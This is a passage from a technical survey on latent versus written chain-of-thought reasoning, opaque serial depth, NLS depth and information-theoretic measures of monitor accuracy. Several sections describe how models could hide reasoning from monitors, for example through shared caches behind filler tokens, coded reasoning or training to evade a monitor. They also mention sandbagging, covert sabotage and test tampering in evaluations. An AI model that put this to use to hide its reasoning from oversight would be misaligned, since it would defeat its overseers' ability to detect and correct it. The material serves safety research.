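Recording which of 1,000 nodes are reachable takes one yes-or-no answer per node, or up to 1,000 bits. A token carries about 17 bits, so even an ideal code would need 59 tokens to record an arbitrary set. A single hidden state nominally has enough bits to hold the whole set.

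In general, the theorem shows that this transformer can solve the problem with D continuous thoughts, where D is the diameter of the graph, the greatest distance from any node to another it can reach. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps, the best method known takes on the order of n² steps on a graph of n nodes. But no one has shown that such a transformer needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave a lower bound for written reasoning to future work, so the theorem doesn't prove that continuous thoughts are better at this problem.

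The construction also assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to one another, so that the model can separate any blend perfectly. That requires at least one dimension per token, but Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 dimensions for 128,256 tokens. Zhu and colleagues note that nearly perpendicular vectors could fit in fewer dimensions. These vectors would interfere slightly with each other, making large blends harder to read.

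### Where each kind of reasoning has the advantage

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the comparison beyond graph search. It represents a calculation as a network of small operations, some of which use the results of others. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation uses the result of the one before.

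Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions. Four can happen at once, then two, then one, so the calculation has a depth of three. Xu and Sato prove that latent reasoning can complete such a calculation in a number of iterations proportional to its depth, because one set of hidden states can hold many intermediate results. Their method for written reasoning handles one operation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the total number of operations.

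They then use circuit classes to compare the two kinds of reasoning more precisely. TC^k is the class of problems that circuits with a reasonable number of logic gates can solve at a depth of about (log n)^k, where n is the length of the input. Latent models with (log n)^k iterations can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while a model that writes out the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). Latent reasoning is therefore strictly more powerful at that number of steps if the two classes differ, which is a standard but unproved assumption.

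These results count steps rather than total work. Each loop reprocesses the whole input, while a written step processes only one new token. Xu and Sato defend the comparison by arguing that modern hardware handles parallel work well, so the waiting time may be similar. Unlike the written construction, their latent one also needs a network that grows with the size of the calculation.

In small trained models, the more accurate method depended on the task. A looped transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops, while a model with written reasoning reached 82.5% after 64 steps. On edit distance, which is the minimum total weight of the edits that turn one string into another, written reasoning reached 94.8% after 64 steps and looping reached 90.7% after eight loops.

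Written reasoning has its own advantage, which is randomness. For example, listing every way to colour a large map so that no two neighbouring regions match would take too long, but with enough colours, a method that makes random choices can quickly give a good estimate of how many there are. A written CoT can run such a method because the model samples its tokens, and this sampling can supply the random choices. In Xu and Sato's latent models, all the steps before an output token are deterministic.

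Xu and Sato prove that, for some counting problems, written reasoning can produce reliable estimates in a reasonable number of steps but latent reasoning can't. They prove a similar result for drawing random samples from a set of solutions. Both proofs assume that some of these problems have fast randomised methods but no fast deterministic ones. In a graph-colouring experiment, the model that reasoned in writing covered the valid solutions fairly evenly, while the looped model, which reasoned in latent space, favoured a small subset.

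This advantage comes from sampling rather than from words themselves. The full-bandwidth transformer has the same randomness because it samples a token at every step as well as passing a vector. A purely latent model could also receive random numbers from an external source, in which case the proof would no longer apply to it.

### Do trained models really hold several paths at once?

Zhu and colleagues found good evidence of superposition in a small two-layer model that they trained from scratch, only on a simplified version of ProsQA. With continuous thoughts, the model solved nearly every puzzle. A 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%, and random guessing would give 50%.

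Its internals also resembled the theoretical construction. At the first step, the second layer gave an average attention score of 2.12 to arrows leaving nodes it had already reached, and 0.04 to other arrows. The thoughts were closer to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones. But the search favored the correct path. By the fourth step, arrows on that path scored 2.23, compared with an average of 0.29 for all reachable arrows.

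The model learned to track several paths even though its training data showed only one correct path per puzzle. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on μ, the strength with which a thought attends to arrows that start from nodes it contains. The model can't follow the arrows if μ is too small, and it overcommits to nodes that many arrows point to if μ is too large. With ordinary softmax attention, a node with two matching arrows would outweigh a node with one by a factor of e^μ, which is 2.7 when μ is 1 but 148 when μ is 5.

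They prove that, under Coconut's training, μ first rises and then stays bounded, so several paths keep comparable weights. In earlier analyses of transformers without continuous thoughts, similar quantities grew without limit. The proof covers a simplified two-layer model with a simpler form of attention and assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy the arrows.

The evidence is much weaker for models that start from ordinary language training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first examined Soft Thinking, which feeds a pretrained model a weighted average of token embeddings at each step. They compared QwQ-32B's hidden states when it received this blend with those when it received only the most likely token. The states were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The blends were rarely real mixtures, and when they were, the tokens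 being mixed were often punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different ways of solving the problem.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained models, with between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters, to solve ProsQA using Coconut, the setting in which Hao and colleagues reported breadth-first search. Deleting the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them. When they applied the logit lens to GPT-2's thoughts, the final answer dominated from the start. In a model trained on written reasoning, the correct next step dominated until the end, when the answer took over. The Coconut model seems to have worked out the answer while reading the question and then carried it through the thoughts.

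Hao and colleagues' controls fit this account. On ProsQA, a model with learned pause tokens in place of continuous thoughts scored 96.6%, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. The shifting probabilities in the puzzle about Alex are also weaker evidence than they appear, because any language model spreads probability over several next words when it is unsure, whether or not it goes on to explore them. Deleting the thoughts tests more directly whether the model needs them, and the model didn't need them on this task.

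Models trained from scratch behaved differently in the same study. Deleting the thoughts from a two-layer model cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Its thoughts gave more probability to the correct next node but left substantial probability on neighbouring wrong ones, as a search over several paths would.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference partly to pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next token. They gave Pythia-1B, an open research model, equal blends of several random tokens. Its predictions became sharply concentrated in the last layers, while those of a copy with random weights stayed uncertain. The effect grew gradually during pretraining, and GPT-2 still showed a similar one after Coconut fine-tuning.

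The width of the hidden state also mattered, as the capacity argument predicts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of about 15 million parameters, making the narrower ones deeper to keep the size similar. With two layers and 768 numbers per state, accuracy was 96.0% with the thoughts and 30.9% without them. With 12 layers and 320 numbers per state, the thoughts raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 70.0% to 72.4%.

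These tests check only for superposition that maps onto tokens, so they could miss alternatives that a model holds in some other form. They also don't cover looped models or models that learned continuous reasoning through reinforcement learning. A larger model trained with latent feedback from the start might use far more of the channel than a fine-tuned GPT-2 does.

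## How much computation fits between two readable steps?

A wide channel lets a model pass more from one hidden step to the next. Oversight also depends on how many hidden steps the model can take in a row before it has to write something readable, because an elaborate plan takes many dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in terms of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, replaces the layer count with a quantity that can be calculated for any neural network.

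Layers are a poor unit for measuring computation because it isn't clear what counts as one. A step that rescales a vector might be its own layer or part of the next one, and an attention layer involves more consecutive operations than a single multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, a measure from the mathematical study of how much computation a problem requires.

### Counting the longest path

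A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations, called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. An example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

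The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that run in parallel don't increase it, so depth measures how long the calculation would take if every gate had its own processor. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because each round can add the remaining numbers in pairs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and puts out one number:

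- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in two rounds (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Different circuits can compute the same function, and the formal definition uses the shallowest:

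Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The circuits' size must also grow at most polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, an enormous table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the circuit given by the network's design. Its depth is an upper bound on the minimum, since another circuit for the same computation might be shallower. Suppose a program multiplies six numbers by weights, adds the products and then adds a constant. Its longest path has 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 gates. Treating the constant as a seventh term in the sum cuts this to 4, because seven numbers also take three rounds to add.

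Opaque serial depth extends the idea of depth to one large circuit that joins all the model's forward passes. People can read some points in this circuit, including the input and the final output, and the opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. When an ordinary model writes 10,000 tokens, every token is a readable point, so the longest opaque path is only as long as one forward pass.

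Complexity theory gives some reason to think that limited depth restricts planning. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve in reasonable time can't be solved by circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. One of them is planning when outcomes are partly random. But these results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so they don't establish whether a depth of several thousand is enough for a particular plan.

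### The depth of a real model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. Each has a depth of 169, made up of 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network that follows it, 68 for four normalisation steps and 2 for additions. The other four layers attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each. Looking up the input token and producing the output add 48:

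22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

About 40% of the depth in a typical layer comes from normalisation, which mostly rescales vectors. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the total depth. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

Calculating such a bound by hand can take several hours for a new design, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that derives one from a model's code in seconds. For Gemma 3, the program's bounds are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand.

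The program's estimates can be further off for other designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the model's weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built one with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for it, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower than standard ones. But their model also had fewer layers than Gemma, 28 compared with 48, and they measured it on much shorter texts.

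When Engels and colleagues ran the same program on Gemma 4, the order was reversed. The program gave a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version, which has 26 billion parameters, and 13,750 for the standard version, which has 31 billion. Much of the mixture model's depth comes from code that sorts tokens by expert to save time and then restores their order. The sorting doesn't change the function the model computes, but the program can't detect that. Comparing two upper bounds can therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

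### How depth grows in other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows as models get larger. In the table, which omits constant factors, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the hidden state and K the number of continuous thoughts.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Where an opaque path can go |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | Up the layers, until the next token |
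| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | Up the layers and along the text |
| Continuous thoughts | L × K × (log T + log D) | Up the layers, then back to the bottom for each thought |
| Persistent opaque memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Through memory into later sessions |

A path through a recurrent network can move up at most L times and along the text at most T times, so its maximum length is L + T. With continuous thoughts, the path can return to the bottom layer and pass through all L layers again, which raises the maximum to L × T. A model with persistent opaque memory can also save vectors at the end of one session, then read them, work on them further and save the result in the next, so the architecture sets no limit on how much hidden computation can go into a stored vector.

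Some recurrent networks are not this deep, because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, regardless of how engineers run the model. Mamba, for example, carries a hidden state from token to token, but a parallel calculation can produce the same outputs with only a logarithmic increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

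Now suppose that Gemma 3 1B used continuous thoughts in the manner of Coconut and spent six of them on the problem about John's books. If the thoughts are unreadable, its depth is roughly

6 × 4,490 = 26,940

Strictly, the model needs a seventh pass to turn the last thought into the first word of its answer, which brings the total depth to about 31,000. With or without that pass, the total is more than twice the depth of Gemma 3 27B. With a thousand thoughts, the small model's depth would be about 4.5 million.

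These figures show how much hidden serial computation the design allows, but the model may do far less. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with Coconut and found that it solved logic puzzles equally well when they deleted its latent thoughts. Those thoughts had multiplied the model's opaque serial depth without contributing to its answers.

### Deciding what is readable

The calculation for Gemma depends on treating continuous thoughts as unreadable. If the logit lens or another verbaliser reliably recovered their content, each thought would end an opaque path and the depth would fall back to about 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any of them can.

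DiffusionGemma's depth depends heavily on whether the vectors it passes between revisions are readable. Engels and colleagues put the depth at 608,016 if the vectors are unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The higher figure assumes the maximum number of revisions, and in ordinary use it would be about a third as large. Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure because the model performs just as well when they cut the vectors down to a few likely tokens, though they acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive.

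Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a state is readable. One is to test whether someone who sees only that state can answer questions about the model's reasoning, including questions chosen to be hard. The other is to look at how training shaped the state. If developers trained it mainly to resemble human writing, or to be text that people approve of, its contents probably mean what they appear to mean. Strong training for other goals makes this less likely.

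Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, turned the second approach into a specific and fairly permissive rule in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues later set it out in a paper. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A state counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
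- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data.
- No gradients flow back through the state during training.

Coconut fails the second condition because its thoughts can be any vector, and the fourth because training sends gradients through them. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens also fails the second condition, even though the tokens are discrete. The full-bandwidth transformer's vectors fail the second condition too, so that model has a high NLS depth even though it writes ordinary words.

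The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer trains a model to encode its hidden state as a long passage of English, decode the passage and carry on from there. The passage would look like written reasoning, but its words would only be a code for the hidden state.

The two groups disagree about some designs, such as Soft Thinking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count its blended token embeddings as readable because they consist of familiar tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends in pretraining. They also treat DiffusionGemma's vectors as unreadable. They welcome the work by Engels and colleagues, but doubt that such methods can fully replace a readable CoT and expect them to work less well on larger models.

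### Two scales that look alike

For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and texts of up to 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives

26 × (4 × 11 + 15 + 17) = 1,976

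Redwood's detailed calculation for the same model gives 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Both groups treat the model's tokens as readable and its hidden states as unreadable. The figures differ mainly because each gate in Redwood's calculation can do more.

A gate in Redwood's circuits can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For example, it can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU in one step. Gemma's hidden states use 16-bit numbers, so two fit on one wire. Sheffield and colleagues also run most normalisation work alongside other operations. Under these rules, the small network's depth falls from 9 to 1, because it maps one number to another and a single gate can compute any such function.

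Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight CoT model with an NLS depth above 17,000. It's tempting to compare this with the 26,940 for Gemma 3 1B with six continuous thoughts and conclude that the small latent model is deeper than all of them. On Redwood's scale, however, the latent model has a depth of about

6 × 1,954 = 11,724

Exceeding 17,000 would take nine forward passes. Because of this, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way. Six thoughts multiply the depth by about six on either scale.

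The 17,000 figure is useful mainly because depth has grown slowly. Among open models, NLS depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years, if this trend holds, parameters and training data increase together as usual, and training compute grows fivefold each year. Running a model's layers twice would double its depth immediately.

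### When loops share a cache

Looping multiplies a transformer's depth by a fixed number if every loop has its own cache, but not if loops share one, as in the memory-saving version of Huginn. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) describes the depth of looped transformers as bounded on the grounds that they pass no more hidden state between tokens than ordinary transformers do, which is true only with separate caches.

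Suppose a model runs eight loops per token but has cache space for only four. Loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 6 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. When loop 1 runs at the next token, it reads the result of loop 5 from the previous token. Each new token can extend the chain of hidden reasoning by about four loops, so over 1,000 tokens the chain can grow to roughly 4,000 loops. The model still writes a token after every eight loops, but those tokens could be filler while the real reasoning passes through the cache.

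Sheffield and colleagues agree that sharing a cache in this way would raise NLS depth very substantially, in proportion to the number of tokens. The definition still works because it takes the longest path through the whole output, but it is a mistake to calculate the depth of one loop and multiply by the number of loops. A low figure is therefore reassuring only if it covers the whole output. OpenAI stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's without specifying whether this covers the whole output.

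### What the measure misses

The main practical advantage of NLS depth is that a developer can calculate it before training, from the architecture, the training plan and how the model will run. Monitorability tests need a finished model, and their results depend on the choice of tasks and monitors.

The drawback is that NLS depth doesn't reflect most of what later training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turns a model's CoT into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. Training a model to evade its monitor, as Anwar and colleagues did, doesn't change NLS depth. Training a model to do several written steps in one forward pass doesn't change it either, although less of the model's reasoning then appears in the text.

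Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. They considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible, but worried that companies would respond by training it to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the reasoning. Developers also couldn't know in advance whether their model would meet the requirement.

A readable state may not explain how the model reached it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a text diffusion model whose draft reads "The answer is 8" after one pass and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Diffusion models that pass only tokens between drafts have a low NLS depth, even though Sheffield and colleagues suspect that these models' reasoning will be much harder to follow than an ordinary CoT.

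The measure can also make a harmless design look deep. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, repeatedly normalises a small table of 16 numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers. Each round of normalisation adds 100 to the depth:

100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200

These operations have no learned weights and handle so few numbers that they can't carry out any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Ignoring the operations shortens the model's longest path by only 25%, presumably because other long paths run parallel to them.

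Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is a less clear case. Its attention layers update a running state as they read, and these updates are harder to run in parallel than Mamba's, which raises its NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues think the higher figure reflects some extra risk, though probably less than if the same depth came from stacking more layers. They suggest a better measure might give less weight to paths that do little computation.

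Depth is also a poor measure of how much computation happens in parallel. A group of agents that exchange hidden states can do far more unreadable computation than a single agent, even if the longest serial path is about the same. Redwood Research therefore calls opaque serial depth an incomplete proxy for hidden communication between models. Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total computation that AI systems can do together without exchanging readable text.

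It is also unclear how much depth is too much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes an earlier proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger to count a model as relying mainly on text if no unreadable path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the limit would allow 250 passes. But Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 an NLS depth of about 8,000, based on its 96 layers, hidden states of 12,288 numbers and context of 2,048 tokens, so 13 passes would exceed the limit.

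Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubts that such limits help much. After consulting experts on circuit complexity, Irving reported their shared view that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low, and called a bound in the hundreds "fake". The essay assumes that Irving meant hundreds of layers rather than operations, because existing models are already more than 100 operations deep.

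The essay also cites evidence that modest increases in depth can matter. In experiments on open-weight models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete without writing any reasoning. The essay notes that these experiments had several confounders, and that looping the same layers would probably help less than adding new ones. It also reports a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

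## How is the loss of monitorability measured?

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model could work out unseen, but it doesn't measure how well a monitor detects what the model actually does. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) start more directly, by asking how much a chain of thought reveals to someone who has already read the prompt.

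### What the text adds to the prompt

Their model has four parts. X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The arrows show what depends on what:

X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y

A monitor that reads only the prompt will already guess Y correctly some of the time. The uplift δ is the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by also reading Z. Anwar and colleagues prove that

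0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the CoT and the property, given the prompt. If that is 0.01 bits, no monitor can gain more than √0.02, or about 14 percentage points.

Overseers often don't know in advance which property will matter, so it helps to relate this quantity to the output as a whole:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the CoT contains no information about the output, the left side is zero and the CoT contains no information about Y. A positive left side doesn't guarantee that the CoT contains information about Y, because all the information could be in the last term. For example, a coding model's CoT might make it obvious which algorithm the program will use but give no sign of whether the program hard-codes the test answers. This fits what Bürger and colleagues found in medical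 diagnosis, where models needed their CoT for the task but left out some of the influences on their answers.

Experiments support the same reading. When Anwar and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to satisfy both a monitor and a flawed test, I(O; Z | X) and the monitor's accuracy fell together. Their rank correlation was 0.93 on short Python tasks and 0.87 on maths problems, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. On a third task, translating theorems into the proof language Lean, the correlation was −0.1.

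Real monitors do worse than the ideal one, which knows exactly how the model turns a CoT into an output and labels every output correctly. Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two errors:

accuracy shortfall ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap is large when the monitor can't tell from the model's writing what the model will do, for example because the words have private meanings. The elicitation error is large when the monitor would misjudge the behaviour even if it knew the output. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to dominate today, since current models are poor at hiding messages in ordinary text. There is no information gap when the monitor is a copy of the model, which may be why the best monitor for a model trained to write coded reasoning is that same model.

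### When the reasoning is a function of the prompt

Anwar and colleagues analyse only written reasoning, but it follows from the definitions that their result also applies to latent states.

Since the question and the weights completely fix Coconut's continuous thoughts, H(Z | X) = 0, and therefore

I(O; Z | X) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | O, X) = 0

The theorem implies that reading the thoughts gives a monitor no uplift, even when the thoughts determine the model's answer. This is correct for an ideal monitor, which has unlimited computing power and could reconstruct the thoughts from the prompt.

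Written reasoning also has zero mutual information given the prompt if the model always picks its most likely token. On the problem about John's books, the model would write 3\*400=1200 every time. A person reading that step still learns something, because they can't compute the model's output from the prompt themselves. A value of zero for latent reasoning therefore doesn't show that it is harder to monitor than text.

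Some latent designs are not deterministic. Huginn starts each token from random noise, and the full-bandwidth transformer samples tokens as it goes, so I(O; Z | X) can be positive for both. But this quantity is still defined for an observer who could compute everything else. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a CoT may help because information is easier to decode from it.

### Information that a monitor can use

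*Usable information* accounts for the observer's limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduces it with the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but don't help someone who can't break the cipher.

The definition fixes a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes or one particular language model. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability given to the truth, that any predictor in V achieves from X. The usable information that Z adds to the prompt is

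I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z)

If V contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information.

None of these papers applies the measure to the oversight cost of latent reasoning, but an invented example shows how it would work. A coding model cheats on half its tasks, and a monitor that sees only the prompt gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, for a surprise of 1 bit. With the written CoT, the monitor gives the truth a probability of 0.9, which cuts the surprise to 0.15 bits, so the CoT adds 0.85 usable bits. For a latent version of the model, a probe on the hidden states gives the truth a probability of 0.7, so the surprise is 0.51 bits and the states add 0.49 usable bits. The oversight cost is then 0.36 bits for a developer with the probe and 0.85 bits for an auditor who can read only text.

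The result depends heavily on V, the family of predictors allowed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a property in a very nonlinear way can contain a lot of information about it but little that a simple predictor can use. The states may therefore still encode a property that a linear probe fails to find.

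A verbaliser, which turns hidden states into text, can't get round a shortage of information in the states. If it computes its text T from the states Z alone, then

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; Z)

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that no translation of the states can reveal whether the program cheats if the states contain no trace of it. A translation can still increase the *usable* information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text does the same.

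The inequality no longer applies in this form if the verbaliser also sees the prompt. A language model that has read John's problem could write "3\*400=1200" without using the continuous thoughts. A fair test therefore has to compare what it writes when given the prompt and the actual continuous thoughts with what it writes when given the same prompt and unrelated states.

### Where the right answers come from

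Usable information is hard to estimate for open-ended behaviour, so most evaluations count how often a monitor is right. Evaluators must therefore know the truth about each run without relying on the model's own account. Guan and colleagues built a suite of 13 evaluations that establish that truth in three ways.

*Intervention evaluations* change something in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor must then judge whether the change influenced the model. In one evaluation, the model diagnoses a patient from a prompt that either includes or omits the patient's own theory of what is wrong. In another, the prompt includes a statement that the model won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous science, which may lead it to give wrong answers on purpose. These evaluations can test for influences that don't show in the answer, but the prompts are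 often artificial.

*Process evaluations* use maths and physics problems that have only a few known methods of solution. For a question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. If the model gets the right answer, it has almost certainly used one of the listed methods, and the monitor has to find that method in the reasoning. A model that finds a new method will look unmonitorable. There is also no good way to count false alarms, because a model with a wrong answer may have used the right method and made an arithmetic mistake.

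*Outcome-property evaluations* are based on behaviour that shows in the result. If a coding task is impossible but all the tests pass, the model must have tampered with something. These evaluations are the closest to what overseers care about, but their labels can be wrong. Guan and colleagues found that monitors often flagged runs in which the model tried to sabotage the task and failed, and that the original labels counted these runs as innocent.

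Each evaluation can give the monitor the CoT alone, the actions alone, or everything. Guan and colleagues describe the actions-only condition as a baseline for how much monitorability would remain if models switched to neuralese. For an auditor without access to the hidden states, the difference in the monitor's performance between seeing everything and seeing only the actions is a rough estimate of how much monitorability would be lost with a fully latent model, if that model behaved the same way.

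The suite can miss narrow losses. Guan and colleagues rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its monitorability fell sharply. Its CoTs shrank, some to a single filler word such as "Weasel". The researchers penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on tests, but only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop.

### Turning verdicts into a score

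AUROC is simple to calculate when we know which runs cheated. Suppose a monitor gives suspicion scores of 90 and 40 to two runs that cheated, and 60, 20 and 10 to three honest ones. There are six possible pairs of a cheating run and an honest one, and the cheating run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it can't show whether any threshold is good enough. If one run in a thousand cheats, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for every run that cheats.

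Guan and colleagues use a score called g-mean², which does depend on the threshold:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate or recall, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it does not flag. With both at 0.99, g-mean² is 0.98 however common the behaviour is. F1, a widely used alternative, would fall from 0.99 to 0.66 as the behaviour went from half of all runs to one in a hundred. This drop would distort a comparison between a latent model and its counterpart that reasons in text if one of them showed the behaviour more often.

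The measured loss of monitorability depends on the score used. If latent reasoning lowers the TPR from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves the TNR at 0.9, g-mean² falls by 0.27. For a monitor that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the two rates, so it falls by 0.15.

Some reports measure monitorability by recall alone. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI does this in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, using the recall of a CoT-only monitor. Guan and colleagues do much the same in process evaluations, where they set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1. A monitor that flagged everything would then get a perfect score, so they also test their monitors on handmade examples that should not be flagged.

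### A hint, followed through the scores

Interventions need a different calculation, because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Take a multiple-choice question and a hint that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model answers 100 times without the hint and picks C 20 times. With the hint, it picks C 80 times out of 100. The total effect of the hint is

TE = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

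At least 60 of the 80 hinted C answers must be due to the hint, which is a share of

R = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for recall if it flags at least this share of the 80 answers, and proportionally less if it flags fewer. Suppose it flags 48 of them, or 0.60. Its adjusted recall is

TPR_mc = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

Now suppose the monitor also flags 2 of the 20 hinted runs that gave another answer, and 10 of the 100 runs without a hint. (Guan and colleagues tell the monitor that the hint was present in both conditions, so that it can't simply check the prompt.) Both true negative rates are 0.90, and the score is

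g-mean² = 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.72

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a simpler score from MonitorBench, a benchmark for CoT monitoring. This score, which does not account for false alarms, is the adjusted recall capped at 1, so here it is 0.80.

Both scores are optimistic about which answers the monitor flagged. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, define causal recall as the share of answers flagged among those that would not have occurred without the hint. The adjusted recall assumes that all 48 flags fell on such answers, giving 48/60 = 0.80. But 20 of the flags might have fallen on answers that would have been C anyway, leaving 28/60 = 0.47. Fu and colleagues prove that the true value lies between these bounds:

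(flagged share + R − 1) / R ≤ causal recall ≤ flagged share / R

with the lower bound never below 0 and the upper never above 1. On this question, three monitors would score as follows:

| Monitor | Capped score | g-mean² | Bounds on causal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| Flags half the runs at random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Flags every run | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

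The choice of bound can change the conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to acknowledge what influenced it, its score on one set of logic problems rose by 12 points by the upper bound but fell by 6 by the lower bound.

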